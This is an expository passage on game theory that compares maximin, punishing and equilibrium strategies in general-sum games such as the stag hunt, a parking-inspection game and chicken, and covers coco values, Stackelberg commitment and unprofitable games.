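An analyst who treats the hunt as a conflict keeps only the opposed part. There, Row gets 1.5 from playing Hare against Stag and 0 against Hare, but 0 and −1.5 from playing Stag. Hare is better whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column, so minimax selects Hare for both hunters. The value of the opposed part is 0, but in the actual game the hunters get 2 each when they could have had 4 each, a payoff that appears only in the shared part.

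The two parts can't be solved separately, because each hunter's incentives depend on both. Against a partner who hunts the stag, Row gains 1 by switching from Hare to Stag, which combines a gain of 2.5 in the shared part with a loss of 1.5 in the opposed part. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy and class struggle who had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had taken them to be "essentially separable". The scholar learned from the book that a single conflict could be non-zero-sum in itself. Splitting the payoffs into two parts is consistent with this, because each player's decision still depends on their sum.

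Hwang and Rey-Bellet divide games differently, first setting aside the payoffs that a player cannot influence. In the stag hunt, each hunter receives 3.5 if the other chooses Stag and 1 if the other chooses Hare, regardless of their own choice. In the remaining payoffs, a hunter gains 0.75 if the two choices match and loses 0.75 if they don't, and also gains 0.25 for choosing Hare or loses 0.25 for choosing Stag. These payoffs form a coordination problem in which Hare has a fixed advantage of 0.5. In the opposed part, (A − B)/2, the advantage is 1.5, because subtracting B also counts harm to the other hunter as a benefit.

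### Players who care only about being ahead

Suppose Row maximizes A − B, its lead over Column, instead of A, while Column maximizes B − A. These two payoffs add up to zero in every cell, whatever the original game was. The new game is the opposed part doubled, so it has the same solutions. Solving the opposed part of the stag hunt therefore shows how two hunters would behave if each cared only about beating the other. Against a partner who hunts the stag, choosing Hare lowers Row's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 4, which increases Row's lead by 3.

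This construction makes minimax applicable to every two-player game by changing the players' goals. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, distinguish it from other kinds of zero-sum thinking for this reason. Someone who applies maximin to their own payoffs in a positive-sum game has adopted a different decision rule, while someone who applies it to relative payoffs is using the normal rule for a zero-sum game, but with new preferences.

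Sometimes players really do have opposed preferences. Two salespeople competing for a single bonus that goes to whoever sells more care about the difference between their sales, not the total. A company that aims to out-earn its main rival has adopted the same goal, perhaps without meaning to. It would have to choose no deal over a joint venture that earned it $5 million and the rival $6 million.

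Many scholars of international politics have argued that governments' concern with relative gains is a major obstacle to cooperation. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that it impedes cooperation between two states, but argues that the effect is much smaller if the underlying game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and smaller still with more than two competitors. The argument for treating a dispute as zero-sum because states watch their rivals is therefore strongest when there are only two states.

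### Using both parts

The opposed part is still useful if the players can make a binding deal. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, add the value of the opposed part to the highest payoff in the shared part, and call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value:

Row's coco value = max over i and j of (A(i, j) + B(i, j))/2 + value of (A − B)/2.

Column's is the same maximum minus the value of the opposed part.

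In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place.

| Vendors' profits ($) | Airport | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without an agreement, both vendors choose the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their largest total, $680, comes when the first works at the beach and the second at the airport. In the opposed part, the first vendor gets 40 or 20 by choosing the airport and 260 or 100 by choosing the beach, so both choose the beach and the value is 100. The coco value splits the $680 equally and then moves $100 from the second vendor to the first, giving them $440 and $240. To reach these payoffs, the first vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the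 second $160 to work at the airport. Each ends up $140 better off than if they had shared the beach.

The shared part determines where the vendors work, and the opposed part, which here measures bargaining strength, determines how they divide the profits. For the stag hunt, the formula gives each hunter 4 + 0, and neither pays the other.

Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) shows that earlier bargaining and arbitration solutions by Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten and others coincide with the coco value when the players can pay each other. A player's coco value never falls when that player gains an extra option, whereas equilibrium payoffs can. In a zero-sum game the shared part of the payoffs is zero, so the coco value equals the minimax value.

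The method requires players who can make binding agreements, can pay each other, and care only about their average earnings. It also needs exactly two players, because a three-player zero-sum game has no minimax value to add to the shared part.

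## How maximin, punishment and equilibrium come apart

Players who can't make binding deals choose their strategies separately. Each might ask which strategy guarantees them the most, which holds the other player's payoff lowest, or which belongs to a pair that neither player would want to abandon alone. A maximin strategy answers all three questions in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game the answers are often different strategies.

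### Two imaginary zero-sum games

The minimax theorem still applies to each player's payoffs separately. For Row, it applies to an imaginary game in which Row has its real payoffs and Column tries only to minimize them. Leyton-Brown's *Game Theory Week 3* finds a player's maximin strategy by replacing the opponent's payoffs with the negatives of the player's own and solving the resulting zero-sum game for an equilibrium. For Row, this gives Row's maximin strategy, Column's punishing strategy against Row, and the value of the game, which is Row's security level. The same method applied to table B gives Column's maximin strategy, Row's punishing strategy against Column, and Column's security level.

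Row's maximin strategy and Row's punishing strategy therefore come from two imaginary games. If B = −A, both games are identical to the real one. Otherwise, they can have different solutions, and neither includes both players' real incentives, which determine the equilibrium.

A parking game from Karlin and Peres shows that maximin, punishment and equilibrium strategies can all differ. A driver can park legally, or illegally in a more convenient spot, and an inspector acting for the city can check or not. A driver who parks illegally gains 10 if the inspector doesn't check and loses 90 if fined. The city loses 10 from illegal parking if the inspector doesn't check and 6 if the inspector does, and it loses 1 if the inspector checks a legally parked car.

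| Parking game | Don't inspect | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Illegal** | 10, −10 | −90, −6 |

The driver can guarantee 0 by always parking legally. The inspector can guarantee −6 by always inspecting, since its worst case is then an illegally parked car. To hold the inspector to −6, the driver has to park illegally every time, which risks the fine. The inspector can hold the driver to 0 by inspecting at least 10% of the time, because the driver's expected payoff from parking illegally is then at most 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

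None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the driver always parks legally, the inspector stops checking; the driver then starts parking illegally, and the inspector starts checking again. In the only equilibrium, the driver parks illegally 20% of the time and the inspector checks 10% of the time. The driver's average payoff is 0 and the inspector's is −2.

| Parking game | Chance that the driver parks illegally | Chance that the inspector checks |
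|---|---|---|
| **Maximin strategy** | 0 | 1 |
| **Punishing strategy** | 1 | 0.1 or more |
| **Equilibrium strategy** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In a zero-sum game, the two maximin strategies would form an equilibrium because (Z4) turns one player's guarantee into a cap on the other's payoff. Here the driver's guarantee of 0 does not cap the inspector's payoff at −6, since the inspector can get 0 by staying at home while the driver parks legally.

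### Whose payoffs set the probabilities

A player mixes two actions in equilibrium only if both have the same expected payoff. When the inspector checks 10% of the time, the driver's expected payoff is 0 whether the driver parks legally, parks illegally, or mixes the two. The driver parks illegally 20% of the time because that is the only rate at which the inspector is also willing to mix, so the rate depends on the inspector's payoffs and not the driver's.

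Suppose the city raises the fine, so that the driver loses 190 instead of 90. In the new equilibrium, the inspector checks half as often, 5% of the time, and the driver parks illegally exactly as often as before. The heavier fine doesn't save the city any money either, since the inspector's average payoff is still −2.

In the running zero-sum game, a single equation makes Row's payoff the same against both columns and makes Column indifferent, because B = −A. In a general-sum game, these are separate equations. For a two-by-two game in which neither player's table has a saddle point, Row's strategy x solves

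for the best guarantee: A(x, Left) = A(x, Right)
for equilibrium: B(x, Left) = B(x, Right).

Leyton-Brown's slides include a game that shows how far apart maximin and equilibrium strategies can be. If the players choose Top and Left or Bottom and Right, Row gets 80 and Column gets 40. Otherwise Row gets 40 and Column gets 80. In equilibrium, each player chooses either action with equal probability. If Row's payoff for Top and Left rises from 80 to 320, Row still plays Top half the time in equilibrium, because Column's payoffs are unchanged, but Column now plays Left only one time in eight. Row's maximin strategy is now to play Top one time in eight, which guarantees 75, while the even mixture guarantees only 60.

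Leyton-Brown reports that people in this game choose Top almost every time when the payoff is 320 and Bottom almost every time when it is 44, though in equilibrium they would choose each half the time in both cases. This is unsurprising, since an indifferent player has no reason to choose the exact probabilities that keep the other player indifferent.

The same mechanism can make a player better off when their payoffs get worse. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. In Karlin and Peres's version, both get 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 2. If they crash, each gets −M. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1 − 1/M and has an expected payoff of 1 − 2/M. Increasing M from 10 to 100 raises this payoff from 0.8 to 0.98, because both drivers swerve more often. As Karlin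 and Peres note, lowering a player's payoffs in a zero-sum game never raises that player's equilibrium payoff.

### The stag hunt solved

The stag hunt pays 4 each if both hunt the stag, 2 each if both hunt hares, and otherwise 3 to the hare hunter and 0 to the stag hunter. If Row hunts the stag with probability p, Row's average payoff is

against a stag hunter: 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p
against a hare hunter: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p.

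If Row hunts the stag with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 3 + p when Column hunts the stag and 2 − 2p when Column hunts hare. The second payoff is always smaller and is largest at p = 0, so Row's maximin strategy is Hare, with a security level of 2. Hare is also Column's punishing strategy against Row. If Column hunts the stag with probability s, Row can get 4s from Stag or 2 + s from Hare, and the larger of these is smallest at s = 0, where it equals 2.

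Comparing 4s with 2 + s also gives the equilibria. Row's best response is stag if s is above 2/3 and hare if s is below 2/3, and the two are equally good at 2/3. The same is true for Column. The game therefore has three equilibria: both hunt the stag and get 4 each, both hunt hares and get 2 each, or both hunt the stag with probability 2/3 and expect 8/3 each.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same payoffs, but the three equilibria here have payoffs of 4, 8/3 and 2. The zero-sum proof compares two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), using a chain of inequalities that begins A(x, y) ≤ A(x, y′). This first inequality is Column's half of (Z3), by which Row's payoff cannot fall when Column departs from equilibrium. With Stag for x and y and Hare for y′, it becomes 4 ≤ 0, which is false. Column's move from Stag to Hare lowers Column's payoff from 4 to 3, but it also lowers Row's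 from 4 to 0.

Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are also maximin strategies, but they need not be in the stag hunt. Stag is part of an equilibrium with payoff 4, yet it guarantees only 0. The mixed strategy in the equilibrium with payoff 8/3 guarantees only 2/3. The line that fails is again (Z3), which implies that an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game always gives at least its equilibrium payoff.

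Interchangeability fails too. If Row plays Stag from one equilibrium and Column plays Hare from another, the result isn't an equilibrium, and Row gets 0, which is 2 less than Row could have guaranteed. The zero-sum proof used (Z3) to show that equilibrium strategies are maximin strategies and (Z4) to show that any two maximin strategies form an equilibrium. The stag hunt happens to satisfy (Z4), because Hare is both the maximin strategy and the punishing one, so the proof fails here only at (Z3).

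The remaining zero-sum property is that the players' average behaviour under a coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and advises both hunters to hunt the stag on heads and hares on tails. Each expects 3 by following the advice, but only 2 by committing in advance to Stag or 2.5 by committing to Hare, so the advice is a coarse correlated equilibrium. On average each hunts the stag half the time, but if they did so independently, each would prefer to switch to Hare, so their average behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium. (Z5) fails here because it would require Row's average behaviour to earn at least 3 against any choice by Column, and it earns only 1 against Hare.

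Nash called a game "solvable" if its equilibria are interchangeable, so every two-player zero-sum game is solvable and the stag hunt is not. In one of his unsolvable examples, both players get 1 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Choosing at random with equal probabilities is each player's maximin strategy, each player's punishing strategy and part of an equilibrium, so the three questions have the same answer in this game. This equilibrium gives each player an average of −4.5, while the other two equilibria give each player 1. The players' interests are identical, but if each plays as though the other were an opponent, they reach the worst of the three equilibria.

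### What an equilibrium guarantees

In every Nash equilibrium, each player gets at least their security level. If (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium and x° is Row's maximin strategy, then

A(x\*, y\*) ≥ A(x°, y\*) ≥ Row's security level.

The first step holds because x\* is a best response to y\*, so switching to x° can't help. The second holds because x° earns at least the security level against everything, including y\*. Column's payoffs don't appear, so the argument doesn't depend on how the two players' interests are related.

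The conclusion is about the pair of strategies, since both steps assume that Column plays y\*. In the parking game, a driver who parks illegally 20% of the time gets 0 on average if the inspector checks 10% of the time, but −18 if the inspector always checks. The inspector would lose nothing by always checking, because the driver's equilibrium strategy makes the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a symmetric game with three actions in which the equilibrium pays each player 5.75 and the maximin strategy guarantees 5.5. The equilibrium strategy earns only 2.5 if the other player switches to one particular action, which is also a best response to that strategy.

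Another danger in games with several equilibria is that the players may choose strategies from different ones. In another game by Hargreaves Heap and Seven, each player's security level is 2. One equilibrium pays the players 4 and 2, the other pays them 3 and 5, and both players get 0 if they aim for different equilibria. If each tosses a coin to choose between the two equilibrium strategies, each gets 1.75 on average, less than the 2 either could have guaranteed.

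By contrast, if both players punish each other, neither can do better than in any equilibrium, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out. A punishing strategy holds the opponent to at most their security level, and every equilibrium gives them at least that. In the parking game, the driver's punishing strategy combined with constant inspection gives the driver −90 and the inspector −6.

### Equilibria that are worse for everyone

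The prisoner's dilemma shows that maximin, punishment and equilibrium can agree and still lead to a bad outcome for both players. In Starr's version, each of two prisoners holds evidence that would get the other convicted of a serious crime with a ten-year sentence. Without the evidence, the sentence is two years. The district attorney offers to halve the sentence of any prisoner who talks.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Silent | Talk |
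|---|---|---|
| **Silent** | −2, −2 | −10, −1 |
| **Talk** | −1, −10 | −5, −5 |

Talking halves a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so it is always the best response. It is also the maximin strategy, since it guarantees at least −5, and the punishing strategy, since it holds the other prisoner to at most −5. The only equilibrium is for both to talk. If both stayed silent, each would serve three years less, but each could then cut another year from their own sentence by talking.

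An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In a zero-sum game, every outcome, including any equilibrium, is efficient because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Starr warns against calling an equilibrium optimal in other games, because some other outcome is almost always better for all the players.

This is easiest to see when players choose amounts. In the lobbying contest of the previous section, each firm spends $25,000 in equilibrium. If one firm cuts its spending by $1,000, its expected gain falls by only about $20, because small changes from the most profitable level have little effect on it. Its rival's gain rises by about $1,020. If both firms cut by $1,000, each is $1,000 better off. Starr draws the same situation as two sets of contour lines, one for each player's costs, that cross at the equilibrium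 and leave a region where both costs are lower. No such region exists in a zero-sum game, because a small change that hardly affects the player who makes it hardly affects the other player either.

### Moving first

In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but Row prefers the football and Column prefers the fashion show.

| Battle of the sexes | Football | Fashion show |
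|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fashion show** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to go to the same event, whichever event it is. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then miss each other with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is also their security level.

Suppose Row buys a football ticket, can't return it, and shows it to Column. Column now gets 1 from the football and 0 from the fashion show, so Column goes to the football. Row gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. Column would like to do the same with a ticket for the fashion show.

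A player who commits to a strategy before the other player chooses is the leader, and the other is the follower. The leader's best commitment is

the x that maximises A(x, y), where y is the follower's best response to x.

This is the Stackelberg solution, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that one of two competing firms benefits from fixing its output first. The follower sees the leader's mixed strategy but not the action drawn from it. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response minimises A(x, y), so the leader solves Row's maximin problem and gets the value of the game. By (Z6), Column would hold Row to that value without any announcement, so Row gains nothing by moving first. In a general-sum game, the follower maximises B, and the leader can choose x with this in mind.

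Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, trace the difficulty to the origins of the theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained the zero-sum solution by imagining two versions of a game, one in which Row commits first and one in which Column does. Planning for the worst case, choosing simultaneously and choosing in sequence all led to the same value, so there was no need to distinguish them. The distinction matters in other games, where the values can differ.

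In the parking game, the inspector can gain a lot by committing to a mixture. If the inspector publicly commits to checking slightly more than 10% of the time, the driver prefers to park legally every day, and the inspector's average payoff is just under −0.1. In equilibrium the inspector checks at almost the same rate but gets −2. The driver can also gain from commitment. A driver who could credibly commit to parking illegally just under 20% of the time would make checking unprofitable and average almost 2 instead of 0.

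| Game and player | Security level | Equilibrium payoffs | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt, either hunter** | 2 | 2, 8/3 or 4 | 4 |
| **Battle of the sexes, either player** | 2/3 | 2/3, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, either prisoner** | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Parking game, driver** | 0 | 0 | just under 2 |
| **Parking game, inspector** | −6 | −2 | just under −0.1 |

Payoffs never fall from left to right in the table. An equilibrium gives a player at least their security level, and a leader can normally do at least as well as in any equilibrium (x\*, y\*) by committing to x\*, to which y\* is a best response. This can fail if the follower is indifferent between several responses, since they may choose one that hurts the leader. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that, with such ties, the leader's possible payoffs form an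 interval, which is a single number in almost all games. In those games, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous version. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the analysis to a wider class of games.

Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in games without ties, a leader whose best commitment is a single action reaches an equilibrium of the original game, as in the battle of the sexes. A leader can therefore do better than every equilibrium, as the inspector does, only by committing to a mixture. They also find that the security level can differ from the payoff of the best commitment even in strategically zero-sum games, each of which has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game. Converting one game to the other changes the part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other player's action.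 A player who moves simultaneously can't influence that part, but a leader can, because the follower reacts to the commitment.

Commitment can also help when the only equilibrium is poor. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower claim, but if the claims differ, it adds $2 for the lower claimant and subtracts $2 for the other. Each traveller wants to undercut the other by a dollar, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2, which is also the security level. A traveller who visibly committed to claiming $100 would receive $97, because the other's best response is to claim $99. Leonardos and Melolidakis find that the best commitment pays the leader and the follower the same amount, close to the best they could jointly achieve. This commitment also resembles how people play the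 game in experiments.

A commitment has to be visible and hard to reverse. In chicken, a driver can tear out the steering wheel and throw it from the car where the other driver can see it. Karlin and Peres describe a street in Jerusalem where only one car fits, and some drivers carry a newspaper to open when they meet another car, to show that they are in no hurry.

The main objection to treating the Stackelberg solution as the general replacement for minimax is that the payoffs don't determine who leads. If both players try to lead, each member of the couple buys a ticket for their own favourite and gets 0, and both drivers throw out their steering wheels and crash. Game theorists have tried adding an earlier stage in which the players choose when to move, but Leonardos and Melolidakis doubt that this settles who leads, since the added stage has rules and assumptions of its own.

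### Choosing among equilibria

Players who can't commit need some other reason to expect the same equilibrium. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if no player gets more in any other equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this is the one where both hunt the stag. An equilibrium is risk dominant if it is the safer choice for players who are unsure what the other will do. In a two-by-two game with two equilibria in single actions, we multiply, for each equilibrium, the amounts each player would lose by departing from it alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant.

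A hunter who abandons the stag while the other pursues it loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1. A hunter who abandons the hares while the other stays loses 2 − 0 = 2, so the product is 4, and hunting hares is risk dominant. A hunter should choose the stag only if the other is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. The criteria therefore select different equilibria, and the better choice depends on how much the hunters trust each other.

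One of Nash's examples from 1951 has two equilibria, with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1), so neither is payoff dominant. If one player departs alone from the first equilibrium, Row loses 5 or Column loses 6, a product of 30. For the second, the losses are 3 and 2, a product of 6. Risk dominance therefore selects the first, and Nash noted, without giving details, that empirical tests showed a tendency towards it. In the battle of the sexes, the products are equal and neither equilibrium is better for both players, so neither criterion selects one.

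## The case for and against playing maximin anyway

Players who can't settle on an equilibrium can still fall back on their maximin strategies, which don't depend on anyone else's plans. Many game theorists consider this too pessimistic outside zero-sum games. But John Harsanyi, Robert Aumann and other leading figures doubted that a rational player should always prefer the equilibrium strategy. They mainly had in mind games where an equilibrium gives a player no more than maximin guarantees.

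### Unprofitable games

Hargreaves Heap and Seven work through one of these games, which Harsanyi discussed in 1964.

| Harsanyi's game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one player would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability 4/5, which gives both of Column's actions an expected payoff of 8/5. Column plays Left with probability 1/2, which gives both of Row's actions an expected payoff of 3/2.

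For the best guarantee, Row plays Top with the probability p that earns the same against either column:

3p + (1 − p) = 2(1 − p), so p = 1/4.

Row's maximin strategy gives Row an average payoff of exactly 3/2 whatever Column does. Column's maximin strategy, Left with probability 2/5, gives Column exactly 8/5 on average whatever Row does. Each player can therefore guarantee their full equilibrium payoff. The equilibrium strategies guarantee less, since Row's averages 2.6 against Left but only 0.4 against Right. Harsanyi called games like this unprofitable.

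The payoffs match because Column's equilibrium mixture has to make Row's two actions equally good. If Row's table has no saddle point, that mixture also holds Row's best payoff to the lowest level Column can force. Column's equilibrium strategy is therefore a punishing strategy, even though Column isn't trying to punish Row. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that, in general, an equilibrium gives a player exactly their security level if and only if the other player's equilibrium strategy is a punishing one.

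Maximin and Nash equilibrium payoffs often coincide in small games. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, considers two-by-two games in which neither player has an action that is always better, and neither is ever indifferent between their two actions when the other's action is fixed. If a player's maximin strategy in such a game is mixed, it guarantees exactly that player's Nash equilibrium payoff. Pruzhansky (2011) gives conditions under which the same is true of larger games whose equilibrium uses every action.

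The result can fail when the maximin strategy is a single action. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, Row's payoffs are 100 and 40 in the top row and 60 and 50 in the bottom row. Bottom guarantees Row 50, but in equilibrium Column plays Left a fifth of the time, which gives Row an expected 52. Row still loses nothing by playing Bottom if Column sticks to the equilibrium mixture, because Top and Bottom are then both worth 52.

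### What the theorists recommended

Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, aimed to give every game a determinate solution. According to Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, Harsanyi held that players of unprofitable games should use their maximin strategies. Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, didn't know what to recommend but thought that maximin seemed preferable. Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, was firmer, writing of such a case that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

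Aumann's example, which Tennenholtz reproduces, has payoffs (2, 6) and (4, 2) in the first row and (6, 0) and (0, 4) in the second. In equilibrium, both players toss fair coins and expect 3 each. Each player also has a maximin strategy that guarantees an average of 3. Tossing the coin offers no higher expected payoff in equilibrium, and it can yield an average of only 2 if the other player departs from equilibrium.

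The usual reply is that mutual maximin isn't stable. In Harsanyi's game, if Row expects Column to play maximin, Row can get 1.6 instead of 1.5 by always playing Bottom. If Column expects Row to play maximin, Column can get 3.25 instead of 1.6 by always playing Left. So if both players believe a theory that recommends maximin to both of them, each has a reason to deviate from it.

This is a strong objection to maximin as a theory of what both players will do, but a weaker one to maximin as advice to one of them. If both act on those forecasts, they end up at Bottom and Left, where Row gets 1, having risked 0.5 to gain 0.1. Column gets 4 there, but if Row foresees Left, Row will play Top and leave Column with 1. The second-guessing stops only at the equilibrium, and even there both players are indifferent between their actions. A player with a reliable forecast should use it, and may do better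 than with either strategy. Without one, Row has good reason to play maximin in this game.

### How people play unprofitable games

Aumann's remark was partly a prediction, and Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested it in two games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. The results supported the doubts about equilibrium play, but the subjects didn't turn to maximin instead. Neither solution accounted for more than 53% of the choices in either game.

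In another experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, subjects chose the probabilities with which they would play each of two actions. Their choices differed greatly from both the Nash equilibrium and the maximin strategies. Quantal response equilibrium described their average behaviour better. In this model, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but make mistakes, and expect others to do the same. Both experiments are evidence against maximin as a description of behaviour, but they don't settle whether it is good advice, since people often fail to follow good advice.

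### Guarding against moves nobody would make

Ismail raises a different objection, that maximin ignores the opponent's payoffs. Suppose we add a third action, Trick, for each player to an unprofitable game equivalent to the one Aumann and Maschler discussed.

| Game with Trick | Left | Right | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −0.01, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −0.01, 0 |
| **Trick** | 0, −0.01 | 0, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

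Without Trick, the equilibrium pays Row 3 and Column 4, and maximin guarantees the same amounts. With Trick, any strategy that uses Top or Bottom could lose a hundredth of a point, so Row's maximin strategy is now Trick, which guarantees 0, and so is Column's. The old equilibrium survives, because a player who switched to Trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. The maximin player therefore gives up a large average payoff to avoid a tiny loss, which the opponent could inflict only by giving up a large payoff too.

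Ismail (2019), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes judging each possible agreement by the worst that could happen if the other player broke it only when that was profitable. By that measure the old maximin strategies are again worth 3 and 4, since neither player would profit by switching to Trick. *Safe Equilibrium*, a workshop paper, offers another compromise, assuming that opponents behave rationally with a specified probability and arbitrarily the rest of the time. Both proposals require a player to know the opponent's payoffs, which maximin does not.

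### When two cautious players do better

Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare how two maximin players do against each other with how two equilibrium players do. They are responding to the argument, associated with the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition eliminates decision rules that fail to maximize payoffs. In one of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's examples, the payoffs only rank the outcomes and the players can't randomize. The game is symmetric, so one payoff per cell describes it.

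| A player's own payoff | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **Plays y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **Plays z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The worst-case payoffs are 1 for x, 3 for y and 4 for z, so two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. That is more than the 5 each would get in the only pure-strategy equilibrium, where both choose y. Maximin loses this advantage if the numbers are ordinary payoffs and players may randomize. The maximin strategy is then an even mixture of y and z, and two players who use it average only 4.5 each. There is also another equilibrium, in which each plays x with probability 1/8 and z otherwise, and it gives each player 6.25.

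A smaller game gives maximin the advantage even with mixing.

| Two-by-three game | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |

Row's maximin strategy is to play Bottom with probability 2/3, and Column's is to play Left. If both play these strategies, each has an expected payoff of 7/3. In the only equilibrium, Row plays Top and Bottom with equal probability, and Column does the same with Left and Right. Row's expected payoff is then 3/2 and Column's is 2.

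The difference comes from Middle, which Column has no reason to play because Left gives Column at least as much whatever Row does. Row would get nothing from Top if Column played Middle, so a cautious Row plays Bottom more often. Without Middle, Row's maximin strategy would use Bottom only a quarter of the time, and both players would get 3/2 from mutual maximin. Bottom is good for Column, and Column's cautious choice of Left is good for Row. As with Trick, Row is guarding against a move that Column wouldn't make, but this time the precaution helps both players.

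Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that this can't happen in a two-by-two game. Suppose that two maximin strategies together paid both players more than every equilibrium. Each player would then get more than their security level. Let Right be the column that hurts Row's maximin strategy more, and Bottom the row that hurts Column's more. Row must play Top some of the time, or Column would get only the security level. Top must also be a best response to Right, or Row could improve the guarantee by playing it less. In the same way, Left must be a best response to Bottom. There are now three possibilities:

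- If neither player wants to leave Top and Left, that cell is an equilibrium, and it pays both players at least as much as mutual maximin.
- If Row prefers Bottom against Left, then Bottom and Left form an equilibrium that pays Row at least as much.
- If Column prefers Right against Top, then Top and Right form an equilibrium that pays Column at least as much.

In the game of chicken, two drivers who both play maximin swerve and get 1 each. If a crash gives each driver −10, this is more than the 0.8 each expects in the mixed equilibrium, but in each of the two pure equilibria one driver gets 2.

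The proof fails with just one extra action. Start from a cell in which neither player is making a best response, and let each player's target action be a best response to the other's action in that cell. Now add amounts to each player's payoffs that depend only on the other player's action, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Choose these amounts so that a player's target action gives a fixed payoff, plus a bonus if the other player also chooses their target action. The target action is then a maximin strategy, because no action gives more than the fixed payoff against the other player's action in the starting cell. Two maximin players always get the bonus. If every equilibrium strategy is mixed, equilibrium players get it only some of the time, so maximin does better than every equilibrium when the bonus is large enough.

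This needs a suitable starting cell. Suppose we mark one best response for Row in each column and one for Column in each row. A two-by-three table has six cells and at most five marked cells, so at least one is unmarked. In a two-by-two table, the four marks can cover every cell. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also give the exact condition for games of any size, including those with equilibria in single actions. Each player's target strategy must be a best response to some mixture of the other's actions, and the added amounts must favour the other player's target strategy over every equilibrium strategy by a sufficient margin.

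The ranking in these examples survives small changes to any of the payoffs. Whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there is an open set of games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium. The opposite ranking is just as robust, and it occurs even in two-by-two games. If the payoffs are (5, 5) and (3, 3) in the top row and (2, 1) and (2, 3) in the bottom row, Row always prefers Top, and the only equilibrium gives each player 5. If both play maximin, Column chooses Right because it guarantees 3, and both get 3.

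The comparison assumes that both players follow the same rule and that neither works out a best response to it. In the two-by-three game, a Column who expects Row's maximin strategy can play Right and raise its payoff from 7/3 to 8/3, which cuts Row's from 7/3 to 2/3. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that being anticipated can also help a player. In their game without mixing, the best response to z is x, which yields 7 instead of 6 and gives the z player 8. Their results refute the claim that cautious rules always lose out, but they don't show that a player facing a particular opponent should adopt one.

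### Guarantees for artificial agents

Tennenholtz defends maximin as a rule for software agents, whose designers may not know whether the other agents will be rational or even work properly. Suppose two programs must each send a message along one of two lines. The fast line is worth 90 to a program using it alone, the slow line is worth 72, and sharing a line halves its value. In the mixed equilibrium, each program picks the fast line two-thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 60, but that strategy guarantees an expected payoff of only 54. Picking the fast line four-ninths of the time gives an expected payoff of 60 whatever the other program does.

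With many senders, the guarantee falls somewhat short of the equilibrium payoff. If the slow line is worth at least half as much as the fast one, a sender can secure about 8/9 of the typical equilibrium payoff, and the worst case is when the others split evenly between the lines. For two lines of any speeds, a sender can secure at least 3/4. The share is much lower in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. In Tennenholtz's model, with many bidders, the safest strategy secures only about 37% of the equilibrium profit.

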